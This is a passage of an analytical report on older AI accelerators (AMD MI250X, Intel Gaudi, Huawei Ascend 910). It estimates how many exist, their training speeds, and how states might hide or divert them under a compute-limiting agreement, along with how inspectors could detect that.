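ROCm is AMD's software stack, the counterpart of Nvidia's CUDA. Few people trained large models with ROCm when the MI100 came out at the end of 2020. PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, first offered a ready-made ROCm version in March 2021. By the time LUMI opened, Norway's research-computing provider Sigma2 was telling its users that anyone working with PyTorch or TensorFlow could use the AMD chips directly.

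That was true for ordinary jobs, but teams training large models still ran into trouble. Luukkonen and colleagues had to adapt a training framework written for Nvidia's chips, including its hand-tuned CUDA code. The paper lists AMD and Hugging Face among its affiliations, so they had expert help. Singh and colleagues, using ROCm 5.7, saw unstable training with Nvidia's Megatron-LM framework and switched to another. They also found that one type of matrix multiplication ran at 6% of peak while others reached 55%. They fixed this by trying three equivalent ways of doing each multiplication during the first training step and keeping the fastest. For their largest model, this cut the calculation time per step from 30 seconds to 13.

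By December 2024, Geiping and colleagues had ROCm 6.2, but they still needed AMD's own version of a key routine because PyTorch's version caused problems. In one configuration, PyTorch calculated the gradients correctly only if the team compiled the model first. Such a bug is worse than a crash because training may continue and produce a bad model.

Singh et al. and Geiping et al. both measured a best matrix speed of 125 TFLOP/s per GCD, although they used different versions of ROCm. Newer software has made the MI250X easier to use, but there is little sign that it can close the gap between 125 and the peak of 192 TFLOP/s. Singh et al. measured 90% of peak on an A100 and cited 82% for an H100. Based on measured rather than peak speeds, an MI250X is worth about 0.31 of an H100, not 0.39.

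AMD's ROCm 7, released in September 2025, still supported the MI100 and MI250X. The MI100 is likely to lose support first. AMD stopped developing ROCm for the MI50, a 2018 chip, after about five years. But old versions of ROCm keep working on old chips, and most of the code is open source, so whoever held these cards could fix bugs and adapt the software to new models without AMD's help. The holder of a stray TPU pod could not do this because Google's library is closed.

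### Using a public machine in secret

A state could no longer hide Frontier or LUMI from an inventory, because the large AMD systems have been on public record for several years. Inspectors could compare that record with any declaration. LUMI's operators published its node count and chip model when AMD announced the MI250X, and they also advertise its place on the TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers, where it was ninth in June 2025. Operators choose whether to submit a machine to the TOP500, so the list would not reveal one that a state had kept secret from the start.

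A known supercomputer's workload is easier to hide than the machine itself. Researchers apply for computing time, and a scheduler places their jobs in a queue. Singh and colleagues got their time through INCITE, a competitive program of the US Department of Energy, which owns Frontier. Geiping and colleagues ran their training in 21 segments of up to 12 hours, adding segments whenever time was available. Limits on job length did not prevent a long run, because a team can save the model at the end of one job and load it at the start of the next.

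A forbidden run on 512 nodes would use only about a twentieth of Frontier. Other users would see a slightly longer queue and might suspect nothing, especially if the project had a harmless title. But the operators would have the scheduler's records of who used which nodes and for how long. They can also measure power use, which rises and falls in a regular pattern as training alternates between calculating and exchanging data. If the government that owned the machine ordered the run, it could tell the staff to keep quiet, but it would have to trust all of them to do so.

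A run on most of Frontier would be much harder to explain. It would shut out hundreds of research projects for weeks, and many of their members work at universities or in other countries.

LUMI would be even harder to misuse. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking and eleven countries funded it together, according to EXCELLERAT, a European center that helps engineers use supercomputers. Finland runs the machine, but if it took LUMI over, its partners would notice that they had lost their share of computing time.

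The greater risk is that negotiators exempt these supercomputers because they are for science. Frontier would then be publicly known but unmonitored, and the United States could train AI models on it without hiding any chips. If an agreement requires owners to declare these machines and lets inspectors see the job scheduler's records, they become one of the easier parts of an inventory to check.

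### What happens when a machine retires

Custody of the chips weakens when a supercomputer is retired and dismantled. Oak Ridge shut down Summit, Frontier's Nvidia-based predecessor, in 2024 after about six years. The Department of Energy has announced that Frontier's successor, Discovery, will be delivered in 2028. Frontier's cards could therefore be retired around the end of the decade, and LUMI's may be retired earlier.

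Governments have sold whole supercomputers before. In 2024, the US government auctioned Cheyenne, a retired weather and climate machine in Wyoming, for about $480,000. Cheyenne had no GPUs, so it was of little use for AI, but the sale was open to the public and the buyer had to arrange its removal. Frontier's owner has no public plan for the machine's cards. It could reuse some in smaller machines, keep others as spare parts, and sell or shred the rest.

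MI250X cards are awkward to resell individually because, in these supercomputers, they sit on liquid-cooled boards with a matching AMD processor and connect directly to the network adapters. A buyer who wanted to train large models would be better off taking complete cabinets, with their network switches and their power and cooling equipment. An MI100 is much easier to move because it fits into a normal air-cooled server, and a small reseller could ship it anywhere, but it has less than a quarter of the MI250X's bf16 speed.

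Taking cabinets would be possible for a state. Frontier opened with more than seventy cabinets, each holding 128 nodes, so the 512 nodes that Geiping and colleagues used would fill four. Cards on Frontier draw around 430 to 480 watts each while training, so the 2,048 cards in four cabinets would need about a megawatt, plus power for processors and cooling. An industrial building with a good electrical connection could supply that. With the same software, the four cabinets could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven weeks.

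The owner could hide cards most easily by declaring the machine scrapped and keeping a small part of it. Inspectors who knew the original count might accept a recycling company's certificate for all 37,632 cards when the company had received only 35,584. The MIRI draft's rule that retired chips count as working until someone certifies their destruction would help only if inspectors watched the destruction or checked serial numbers. They could do either fairly cheaply for Frontier and LUMI, because each machine has one owner of record, one site and a known number of cards. These checks would miss any MI250X cards that private buyers never announced, as well as nearly every MI100.

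## Intel's Gaudi: few chips sold and a stock that was written off

Intel never found public buyers for Gaudi on the scale of Frontier or LUMI. A few clouds and one research center adopted it, server makers sold it to private companies, and Intel was left with a large stock that it could not sell as planned. That stock may contain more capacity than all the older Gaudi chips in use.

### Ethernet on the chip

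The first Gaudi has one engine for multiplying matrices and eight programmable cores for other arithmetic. Gaudi 2 has two matrix engines and 24 cores. Gaudi 3, launched in 2024, is too new to count as old, but Intel's accounts combine the generations.

Unusually, Intel built the network ports into the chip. Venigalla and Khudia's *LLM Training and Inference with Intel Gaudi 2 AI Accelerators*, a test by the software company Databricks, reports that each Gaudi 2 has 24 Ethernet ports of 100 gigabits a second. The chips come in servers of eight, and each chip uses 21 ports to reach the other seven and three to reach other servers. One server can therefore send 2,400 gigabits a second to the rest of a cluster, compared with the MIRI draft's threshold of 25 gigabits a second.

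Gaudi's ports use standard Ethernet, so a state could link the servers with switches that many companies sell. This makes Gaudi easier to set up in a new building than TPU pods or Frontier's cabinets, which need their own special networks. A server draws up to 7.5 kilowatts, so 1,000 chips would need just under a megawatt, plus cooling.

### How many Intel sold

Intel does not publish Gaudi sales in units. It forecast more than $500 million of Gaudi revenue for 2024 and then scrapped the forecast, according to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper. In June of that year, Intel had announced list prices of $65,000 for a board with eight Gaudi 2s and $125,000 for one with eight Gaudi 3s, or $8,125 and $15,625 per chip. The missed target would have meant:

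- $500 million ÷ $8,125 ≈ 61,500 chips, if all were Gaudi 2
- $500 million ÷ $15,625 = 32,000 chips, if all were Gaudi 3

Calcalist describes the target as one for Intel's "new" processors, so Gaudi 3 was probably meant to bring in much of the revenue. Large discounts would mean more chips sold for the same revenue. Including sales in 2022 and 2023, a reasonable guess is that Intel sold 10,000 to 40,000 Gaudi 2 chips, or about 4,400 to 17,500 H100e. There is too little evidence to guess how many first-generation Gaudi chips it sold.

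### Where the chips went

| Site | Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud (DL1 instances) | Gaudi 1 | not public | – |
| Voyager, San Diego Supercomputer Center | Gaudi 1 | 336 | – |
| Intel's own cloud | Gaudi 2 | at least 1,024 | 447 |
| Stability AI's cluster | Gaudi 2 | 4,000 announced | 1,746 |

Amazon began renting out servers with eight first-generation Gaudis in 2021. The US National Science Foundation paid for Voyager, a research machine with 42 such servers. The figure for Intel's cloud comes from a benchmark run on 1,024 chips. The hardware news site TechPowerUp reported the run, based on Intel's statement.

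Intel announced the 4,000-chip machine in September 2023, with Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, as its main customer. The machine may share chips with Intel's cloud, so adding the two rows could count some chips twice.

These sites would be fairly easy to inspect. The server makers Supermicro and WiWynn also sold Gaudi machines for customers to install in their own buildings, and there is no public list of those customers. A state looking for Gaudi 2 chips already in servers would probably find them in those customers' buildings.

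### Sales in China

In July 2023, Intel launched the HL-225B, a version of Gaudi 2 for China with 21 Ethernet ports instead of 24. Intel reduced the number because the export rules of October 2022 restricted fast chips whose links carried 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions. Twenty-four ports carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second, while 21 carry 525, or about 589 with the chip's connection to its host processor.

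The United States closed this gap in October 2023. The new rules dropped the link-speed test and restricted any data-center chip whose TFLOP/s multiplied by the bit length of its numbers was 4,800 or more. Gaudi 2 scores 6,912 (432 TFLOP/s × 16 bits). The rules took effect that November, so Intel had about four months to sell the Chinese version without a license.

Intel has not said how many Gaudi 2 chips it shipped. Gaudi 2 was still a small product in 2023, so a few thousand seems more likely than tens of thousands. Intel later planned slower versions of Gaudi 3 for China. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Intel had told Chinese customers it would need a license for chips above certain memory and link speeds. The memory speed limit was 1,400 gigabytes a second, well below a standard Gaudi 2's 2,450.

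### Benchmark speed

MLPerf, a set of standard speed tests for AI hardware, includes one based on GPT-3. Intel (2023) completed it in 311 minutes on 384 Gaudi 2 chips, using the 16-bit number format bf16. The run used PyTorch and DeepSpeed, Microsoft's open-source library for splitting training across chips. Later that year, Intel switched to the 8-bit format FP8 and cut the time to 153.58 minutes on the same number of chips. A 1,024-chip run in Intel's cloud took 66.9 minutes, so each chip was about 86% as fast as in the 384-chip FP8 run.

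In the 2023 bf16 test, an H100 was 3.6 times as fast as a Gaudi 2, IEEE Spectrum reported. That comparison flatters Nvidia, whose machines were already using FP8. Venigalla and Khudia compared the chips in bf16, training several models from Databricks' MPT family on single servers:

| Chip | Average speed (TFLOP/s per chip) |
|---|---|
| AMD MI250 | 152 |
| Nvidia A100, 80 GB | 196 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 240 |
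| Nvidia H100 | 437 |

By this measure, a Gaudi 2 is worth 0.55 of an H100, more than the 0.44 expected from its specifications, because it reached 56% of its peak and the H100 only 44%. The Gaudi 2's speed also fell only slightly on a larger cluster, from 262 TFLOP/s per chip on one server to 244 on twenty servers with a 7-billion-parameter model.

The GPT-3 test is much shorter than GPT-3's training. In the FP8 run, 384 chips each did 368 TFLOP/s for 153.58 minutes, a total of about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. By the usual formula, that is enough to train the model on 1.2 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the 300 billion OpenAI used. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, says that Gaudi can support GPT-3 training with 384 cards. At their benchmark speed, the chips would need about 26 days for the full training, but no one has published such a run.

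The test also starts from a partly trained copy of the model and stops at a set accuracy. It is therefore little evidence of how often servers would fail over several weeks, how much time restarts would take, or whether the arithmetic would stay stable late in training.

### A two-week run in 8-bit arithmetic

*Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs* (Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of late failure. The team, from Intel and Israel's Technion university, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 256 Gaudi 2 chips. With standard FP8 methods, training went well for about 200 billion tokens and then broke down, whereas earlier FP8 studies had stopped at 100 billion.

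They traced the fault to SwiGLU, a component of Llama 2 and many other language models that multiplies two values computed from the same input. Over a long run, the two sets of parameters behind these values can become nearly identical (or exact opposites), and the product then grows with the square of the input. FP8 covers only a narrow range of numbers, and the usual method adjusts that range according to recent training steps, so a sudden large value falls outside it.

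Fishman and colleagues solved the problem by giving each channel of the SwiGLU output its own scaling factor. The repaired version trained on 2 trillion tokens in 15 days and matched a bf16 model on standard tests. In a comparison on eight chips, it ran 34% faster than bf16. A state worried about FP8 could use bf16 instead, but training would take about a third longer.

The full run averaged about 70% of the eight-chip test's speed per chip. In the test, eight chips processed 16.89 samples a second, or about 69,000 tokens a second at Llama 2's usual 4,096 tokens per sample. At the same speed per chip, 256 chips would have finished the full run in 10.5 days. Slower exchanges between servers and any stoppages would account for part of the difference.

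The run took about 8 × 10²² FLOP, so each chip averaged about 240 TFLOP/s of useful work, or 56% of its 16-bit peak. At that rate, the same 256 chips would reach 10²³ FLOP, the MIRI draft's cap on further training, in 19 days. A cluster of 1,024 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 47 days if each chip sustained the same rate.

Other published runs on Gaudi 2 are smaller or more experimental. Venigalla and Khudia trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 133 billion tokens with 128 chips and saw no instability. *FP4 All the Way* describes another 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 256 chips with 4-bit numbers, a format that Gaudi 2 can only simulate. There is much less evidence about the first Gaudi. *GFormer* (2024) tested ways to speed up language and image models, but used only one of the eight chips in an Amazon DL1 server.

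### SynapseAI after Gaudi

Gaudi's software stack is called SynapseAI. To use it, a programmer installs Intel's version of PyTorch and usually has to change only a few lines of code written for Nvidia chips, such as the line that names the device. DeepSpeed also works on Gaudi, as does Optimum Habana, an add-on for Hugging Face's widely used model library.

Intel was still releasing new versions of SynapseAI, Gaudi's software, in 2025, with PyTorch as the main framework. But Intel said in its annual report for 2024 that Falcon Shores, the planned successor to Gaudi, would become an internal test chip. The company turned instead to Jaguar Shores, which it describes as its first generally programmable GPU for AI. Intel's engineers will therefore have less and less reason to adapt SynapseAI to new kinds of model.

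That would not stop an existing Gaudi cluster from training. Its owner could keep an old version of SynapseAI and train a conventional model such as Llama 2, which already works. Intel offers SynapseAI as a public download, so copies are easier to find than copies of Google's libtpu. But its compiler is closed-source, so the owner would have to work around any bugs in it, as with a TPU.

### The written-off stock

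The same annual report records $922 million of inventory-related charges for Gaudi in 2024, nearly twice the sales target that Intel had missed. Further charges may have followed. Intel (2025) lists $800 million of impairments and $200 million of one-time costs in its second-quarter summary, but the summary does not specify whether any of these related to Gaudi.

Under American accounting rules, a company has to write down inventory when it no longer expects to recover the cost. Written-down chips may work perfectly, and the company may still sell them. For example, Intel reported that its networking division had a lower cost of sales in 2024 partly because it sold inventory it had written down earlier.

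The size of the charge gives a rough idea of how many chips could be involved. Suppose that it covered only finished chips, wrote them down to zero and valued them at list price:

- $922 million ÷ $8,125 ≈ 113,000 Gaudi 2 chips, or about 50,000 H100e
- $922 million ÷ $15,625 ≈ 59,000 Gaudi 3 chips, or about 103,000 H100e, if each has four times the bf16 peak of a Gaudi 2

Intel values inventory at cost, which should be well below list price. Epoch AI puts the cost of high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive part of many AI chips, at $10 to $20 per gigabyte, or $960 to $1,920 for a Gaudi 2's 96 gigabytes. If each chip cost $4,000 in total, the charge would cover 230,000 chips. But the charge may also include unfinished silicon, memory that Intel never attached to a chip, and payments to suppliers for canceled orders. The number of working chips could be from a few thousand to well over 100,000.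 Even 20,000 Gaudi 2s would have a higher combined peak performance than all of LUMI's GPUs.

No public record shows what happened to the written-off Gaudi chips. Intel could have sold them cheaply, installed them in its own cloud, scrapped them or left them in a warehouse. Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter to June 2026, lists inventories of $12.5 billion on the balance sheet, with no separate line for Gaudi.

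Private records should contain more detail. Intel needs serial numbers and shipping records to run its warehouses and honor warranties, and a recycling company would normally document what it destroyed. Tax files may also help. In *Thor Power Tool v. Commissioner* (1979), the US Supreme Court refused a company a tax deduction for excess stock that it had written down but kept on sale at the old prices. If one of Intel's American companies claimed such a deduction for Gaudi, it should have evidence that it scrapped the chips, sold them or offered them at a lower price.

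The United States would be best placed to obtain this stock quietly, since Intel is an American company and the US government now owns a large stake in it. It would still need host servers, and Intel's warehouse staff would know that the chips had left. Other states would have to buy through resellers, and Intel might not know the final customer. TSMC could give inspectors an independent count of the wafers it made for each Gaudi generation. From that count and the share of chips that passed testing, they could estimate total production and compare it with Intel's records of chips sold, scrapped and still in storage.

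## Huawei's first Ascend 910: a Chinese design made in Taiwan

TSMC's wafer records would also show how many first-generation Ascend 910s could exist, because TSMC made the compute die for every one. Huawei designed the chip in China, but no Chinese foundry could manufacture it at the time, and American rules ended its production in September 2020. China's stock of these chips therefore can't grow, and it shrinks as they fail.

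Huawei launched the chip in Shenzhen on August 23, 2019, together with its training framework, MindSpore (Huawei, 2019). Production lasted only about another year. American companies already needed a license to supply Huawei, and in May 2020 the US government extended that requirement to foreign foundries that use American technology to make Huawei's designs. *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* (Frumusanu, 2020) reported that TSMC had stopped accepting Huawei's orders on May 15 and was using a grace period to finish existing ones. The last shipments were due in mid-September, according to Caixin (2020).

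In 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made processor in a newer Huawei AI chip. Fortune (2024) reported that Huawei said it had not produced chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect. However Huawei obtained them, these processors went into later chips, so they don't add to the stock of first-generation chips.

### Five variants and a confusing name

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) produced the most detailed public comparison of the Ascend generations, using Huawei's technical documents and those for more than 20 servers. It found five variants of the 2019 chip: the 910 A, 910 A Pro, 910 A Premium, 910 B and 910 B Pro. They have 30 to 32 active cores, and the fastest appears to reach 320 TFLOP/s.

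*Huawei launches Ascend 910 processor, MindSpore AI computing framework* (Telecompaper, 2019) gives a lower launch figure of 256 TFLOP/s in fp16, at up to 310 watts. Both figures remain in use. CMC Microsystems, a Canadian organization that gives researchers access to chip technology, lists an eight-chip Huawei server at 2.56 petaFLOP/s (2,560 TFLOP/s), or 320 TFLOP/s per chip. Huawei also sold a plug-in card that it rated at 280 TFLOP/s. On paper, a first-generation Ascend 910 therefore has between 0.26 and 0.32 times the throughput of an H100, and the fastest variant matches an A100.

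The "910 B", with a space, is a first-generation chip made by TSMC, while the "910B" is a second-generation chip made by the Chinese foundry SMIC. A missing space in a sales record could therefore cause a whole shipment to be assigned to the wrong generation. Memory size does not always distinguish the two, since one version of the 910B has 32 gigabytes, like the older chip. The number of active cores does, because the 910B has only 20 to 25, fewer than the older chip.

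### One vector unit per core

Each core has a matrix unit, which does the large multiplications that make up most of training, and a vector unit for the smaller steps in between, such as rescaling results. The matrix unit often needs the vector unit's output before it can continue, so a slow vector unit leaves it idle.

CSET thinks the vector unit was probably a bottleneck on the first Ascend 910. Its main evidence is that Huawei put two vector units in each core of the next generation. Huawei's engineers say in their paper on the original design that they chose the vector unit's speed to avoid such a bottleneck. CSET did not measure the delay, so its size is unknown.

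The second vector unit also complicates comparisons of peak throughput. For the first generation, Huawei counted only the matrix units. For the second, it counted the vector units as well. CSET breaks down the rise from 320 to 400 TFLOP/s as follows:

- 40 TFLOP/s from a higher clock speed
- 20 from the extra vector unit in each core
- 20 from the change in counting

The newer method would give the first-generation chip a peak of 340 TFLOP/s. The older method is better for calculating H100e, because Nvidia's figure of 989.5 TFLOP/s also counts only matrix units. The two methods differ by about 6%, which is much less than the uncertainty about how many chips exist.

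### How many exist

Huawei has never published the total number of Ascend 910 chips. Tan (2019), in *Huawei steps up its AI game with the Ascend 910*, reported that customers could get the chip only inside other products or through cloud services. Most of the public evidence therefore concerns large installations.

The biggest known cluster of first-generation Ascend 910s is Cloud Brain II at Pengcheng Laboratory, a government-backed research institute in Shenzhen. *Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System of the Peng Cheng Cloud Brain* (Gao, 2020), by the laboratory's director, lists 4,096 of the chips at 256 TFLOP/s each, or just over 1,000 petaFLOP/s in total. Huawei and the laboratory moved the machine into a Shenzhen industrial park in September 2020, the same month that TSMC's shipments to Huawei ended, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test*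 (2020).

Chinese cities then began to build AI computing centers around Huawei's chips and rent out time on them. The centers usually publish their capacity but not their chip count. Dividing the capacity by the chip's peak speed gives a rough count. A center of 100 petaFLOP/s would need 391 chips at 256 TFLOP/s or 313 at 320. The higher rating probably applies to many of them. Huawei's *Diversified Computing Cluster Solution* gives 20.48 petaFLOP/s for one cabinet of its Atlas 900 cluster, which matches 64 chips at 320 TFLOP/s, and five such cabinets make a center of about 100 petaFLOP/s.

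This method works only for Ascend capacity that opened before the 910B became available. The 910B first appeared in technical documents in October 2022, and CSET considers it unlikely that Huawei offered it to customers before early 2023, so capacity that opened by the end of 2022 should be almost entirely first generation.

| Site | Capacity by the end of 2022 (petaFLOP/s) | Chips |
|---|---|---|
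| Cloud Brain II, Shenzhen | 1,049 | 4,096 |
| Wuhan | about 200 | 625–781 |
| Changsha, with the rest of Hunan province | 200 (target) | 625–781 |
| Zhengzhou | 100 | 313–391 |
| Total | about 1,550 | 5,700–6,000 |

China Daily's *Phase-two of Wuhan AI center begins operation* (2022) reported that Wuhan's center doubled in size in February 2022. Zhengzhou's opened in October 2021. The Hunan figure is less certain because it comes from the provincial government's plan for 2022 to 2025, *湖南省算力支撑能力提升行动方案*, and may include chips from other makers. But CSET lists the Changsha center among the users of a server built around the first Ascend 910, along with centers in Chongqing and Guizhou whose capacity is missing from the table.

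The documented sites hold about 1,600 H100e, a little over a third of LUMI's peak. CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2023), a white paper from a Chinese government research academy, provides a rough basis for an upper figure. It counts 25 AI computing centers, from all suppliers, operating in China in 2022. If all 25 used Ascend chips and had 300 petaFLOP/s each, the size that Zhengzhou was planning to reach, they and Cloud Brain II would together have about 8,500 petaFLOP/s, or 27,500 to 33,400 chips.

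A reasonable range for large sites is thus 6,000 to 33,000 chips, or about 1,600 to 8,600 H100e. The top is generous, since some of the 25 centers used other makers' chips and most were probably smaller. But the estimate leaves out private companies, Huawei's own cloud and any chips that never left a warehouse.

Wuhan's second phase opened 17 months after TSMC's last shipments, so Huawei or one of its partners must have been storing several hundred chips, and probably more. In September 2020, Huawei's chairman, Guo Ping, said the company had enough supplies to keep its enterprise and carrier businesses going (Taipei Times, 2020). His remark covered much more than AI chips and doesn't show how many Ascends were in stock.

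Manufacturing capacity does not give a useful upper limit either. CSET calculates that a wafer has room for 120 of the chip's compute dies. If 60% of them worked, TSMC could have made 33,000 working dies from fewer than 500 wafers, a small order for a foundry of its size. Huawei could have ordered several times as many wafers before the deadline, although it also needed wafers for its smartphones. The true total could therefore be well above the range, and TSMC is the only company outside China likely to know it.

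### Capacity that belongs to later chips

Most Ascend capacity in China comes from later chips, and counting it as first generation would greatly inflate the estimate. Hunan planned to increase its AI capacity from 200 petaFLOP/s in 2022 to 1,500 in 2025, and Huawei could supply the increase only with later chips. Cloud Brain II's successor at Pengcheng Laboratory was to have up to 16,000 petaFLOP/s from the 910C, according to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023). Dividing that figure by the original 910's 256 TFLOP/s would count 62,500 first-generation chips that TSMC never made.

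It is unclear which chip generation some centers use, including one in Tianjin that Li describes in *Huawei helps build a new AI computing center*. The table therefore omits the Tianjin center, whose planned 300 petaFLOP/s would take 940 to 1,170 first-generation chips.

Newer machines have also made the old chips a very small part of China's AI computing capacity. Digital China Summit (2026), the website of a government conference, reported in June that a national monitoring system covered 1.37 million petaFLOP/s, about 72% of the country's total, which implies a total of about 1.9 million petaFLOP/s. Even the upper estimate for the first Ascend 910 is less than half a percent of that, assuming the totals use similar number formats.

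### PanGu-α on 2,048 chips

*PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes the first large language model trained on these chips, a Chinese model with 207 billion parameters. It was trained on 2,048 chips of Cloud Brain II and was one of the largest in the world at the time, with more parameters than GPT-3.

At 16 bytes per parameter, a model of that size needs about 3.3 terabytes of memory, but one chip has only 32 gigabytes. The team divided the model's 64 layers into 16 stages and gave each stage to one server, whose eight chips shared the work within each layer. A full copy of the model took 128 chips with 4.1 terabytes in total, and the cluster held 16 copies, each processing different text. This arrangement kept the heaviest traffic on the fast links inside each server. Only the exchange of gradients had to cross between racks, and the chips could do that while still calculating.

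Partway through, the team cut the run to 1,024 chips to free the others for different experiments. The model's error was still falling when training stopped, and Zeng and colleagues call it under-trained. The published schedule of 260,000 steps works out to about 409 billion tokens and 5 × 10²³ FLOP, although the paper's table of data sources suggests closer to 320 billion tokens. That is around two tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had about the same ratio, and developers later settled on twenty or more, so the shortfall reflects how people trained models in 2021 more than it reflects the Ascend chips.

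PanGu-α shows that Huawei's hardware and software could train a very large dense model across thousands of chips, on a network with the same bandwidth per server as Frontier's. It is less useful for estimating speed, because the account of the training omits its duration and utilization cannot be calculated from it. Huawei also trained PanGu-Σ, a sparse model with about a trillion parameters, on Ascend 910s, and Baidu used them for at least part of the training of ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

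### CodeGeeX and the 3% average

CodeGeeX, a model that writes computer code, is a better guide to speed. Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2023) report in *CodeGeeX* that they trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 850 billion tokens with 1,536 first-generation chips between April and June 2022. The team came from Tsinghua University, the start-up Zhipu AI and Huawei, so it had expert help.

The run took about two months, or 61 days, which is enough to calculate its average utilization:

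- Training FLOP: 6 × 13 billion × 850 billion ≈ 6.6 × 10²²
- Average speed: 6.6 × 10²² ÷ 5.27 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s
- Per chip: 1.26 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 1,536 ≈ 8.2 TFLOP/s

That is 3.2% of the chip's 256 TFLOP/s, or 2.6% if these were the 320 TFLOP/s variant. The paper also reports the speed of training before and after the team improved the software, and both figures are higher than the average:

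| | Tokens per day | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of 256 TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole run | 13.9 billion | 8.2 | 3.2% |
| Before the improvements | 24.2 billion | 14.2 | 5.6% |
| After the improvements | 54.3 billion | 31.9 | 12.5% |

At 24.2 billion tokens a day, the run would have taken 35 days, and at the best measured speed, only 16. It took 61 days, so either the chips made no lasting progress for at least 26 of them, or they ran for long stretches below both measured speeds. The most likely reasons are crashes, restarts and repeated steps. Zheng and colleagues mention "numerous unknown technical and engineering challenges", which they attribute to Ascend and MindSpore being new.

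Their improvements fit CSET's explanation of the chip's weakness. They combined several small operations into single ones, spread a normalization step over multiple cores, and used a simplified activation function because it ran more efficiently on the Ascend 910. Each change speeds up the work between matrix multiplications, which the vector unit mostly handles. A tuning tool also picked the fastest version of each operation before training started.

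Even the best speed is poor compared with those of the other old chips. The MI250X managed about 30% in long runs and the TPU v4 46%, while Gaudi 2 reached 56% using 8-bit arithmetic. However, short benchmarks suggest the Ascend hardware is capable of much more. Gao's slides include MLPerf results from June 2021, in which 1,024 Ascend 910s trained an image-recognition model in 0.65 minutes and 1,024 A100s took 0.58. The A100s had about a fifth more peak throughput, so the two chips were about equally efficient in that test.

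ResNet-50 is small enough to fit on one chip, and Huawei's engineers had strong reason to tune the software for a famous benchmark. The 39-second test was also too short for crashes to matter. CSET concluded that the chip matched the A100 in its specifications but fell short in practice. Much of the gap in CodeGeeX most likely came from immature software and lost time, and some from the vector unit, whose limits software can't fully fix.

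How long a state's hidden run would take depends heavily on which figure applies. All of Cloud Brain II's 4,096 chips would take about 345 days to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at CodeGeeX's average speed, but about 89 days at its best speed. For further training of an existing model, the 1,536 chips that CodeGeeX used would reach 10²³ FLOP in 92 days at the average speed or 24 days at the best. A team starting today would know about problems that Zheng and colleagues had to discover, so the best speed (12.5%) seems a fairer assumption than the average (3%). But that rate comes from one project, and the paper gives no evidence that the chips could sustain it for months.

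### MindSpore and CANN

Huawei's software has two main parts. CANN, the lower layer, is the counterpart of Nvidia's CUDA and contains the libraries that run each operation on the chip. MindSpore, the upper layer, is the counterpart of PyTorch. Before training starts, it compiles the whole model into a fixed plan, which it can optimize.

MindSpore's most useful feature for large models is its Auto-parallel module. A programmer writes the model as if for one chip and adds notes on how to divide each operation, and the module works out which data the chips must exchange. Zeng and colleagues used it to train PanGu-α. Its code is public, so engineers outside Pengcheng Laboratory can use the method too.

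In 2021 and 2022, the main problem was that almost nobody outside Huawei's circle used any of this. Most published models came with code for PyTorch or Google's TensorFlow, which someone had to rewrite for Ascend. Pengcheng Laboratory and its partners organized events at which programmers converted models in batches. According to Gao, the first three rounds produced more than 70 models, over 60% of all the converted models in MindSpore's public library. SHINE's *Interconnected national AI computing network debuts* (2022) reported that Huawei's platforms had attracted 2 million developers by mid-2022, but that figure includes people who program Kunpeng, Huawei's general-purpose processor, and may never have used an AI chip.

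Huawei's software has improved much since, mostly for newer hardware. The company now offers an adapter for running PyTorch programs on Ascend chips. Lockwood notes that the Ascend 950 had entered commercial use by September 2026, so the 2019 chip is several generations behind. The latest releases of MindSpore and CANN may no longer support it. Even if they do, Huawei probably writes its fastest routines for cores with two vector units, and those routines may run badly or not at all on the older design.

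A covert project could manage without new software releases. CodeGeeX, a 13-billion-parameter model, was trained with MindSpore 1.7, which would still run on the same chips with the matching version of CANN. The chip's lack of bf16 would remain a problem. Zheng and colleagues had to train in fp16, rescale the gradients during training, and switch to 32-bit arithmetic for the steps most sensitive to precision. Newer kinds of model would need more adaptation, but the engineers who know the chip best work for Huawei, a Chinese company.

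### Public owners and movable cabinets

Most of the chips in the table belong to laboratories and city projects that Chinese authorities fund, so Beijing could get access without buying anything, though current users would lose computing time. Huawei said in July 2022 that its city centers had run at full capacity from the day they opened, according to Huanqiu's *算力网络,AI先行,昇腾AI助力运营商数字化转型* (2022). Huawei sells the machines, so it has an interest in saying this, as Google did with its remark about its old TPUs. The centers may also be less busy now that newer chips are available.

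The hardware would be fairly easy to move. Each eight-chip server has eight 100-gigabit Ethernet ports, so a state could link the servers with standard data-center switches, as it could with Gaudi. The ports use the RoCE protocol, which lets one server write directly into another's memory. If installed as Huawei's Atlas 900 system, the 1,536 chips used for CodeGeeX would fill 24 liquid-cooled cabinets and draw up to 1.1 megawatts. All of Cloud Brain II would fill 64 cabinets and draw up to 2.9 megawatts.

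Spare parts would be the harder problem. The chips are now at least six years old, and no public record shows how many have failed or what happened to those that newer machines replaced. Huawei cannot order more from TSMC, and the 910B is a different chip, not a drop-in replacement. Anyone running a hidden cluster would have to set aside working chips at the start or take them from other centers, whose operators would notice.

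## Chinese chips made after 2020: what domestic production adds and how badly it is known

China is still adding to its stock of later AI chips, but not to its stock of the first Ascend 910. Two of the later chips are starting to age. Huawei's 910B reached customers around the start of 2023. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, launched its Siyuan 590 the same year. Officially, SMIC makes the compute dies for both in China.

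Public estimates of how many of these chips exist vary widely. For the 910B in 2024 alone, the highest estimate exceeds the lowest by 250,000 chips, which together would have more than five times the computing power of the Frontier supercomputer.

### Chinese dies, Korean memory

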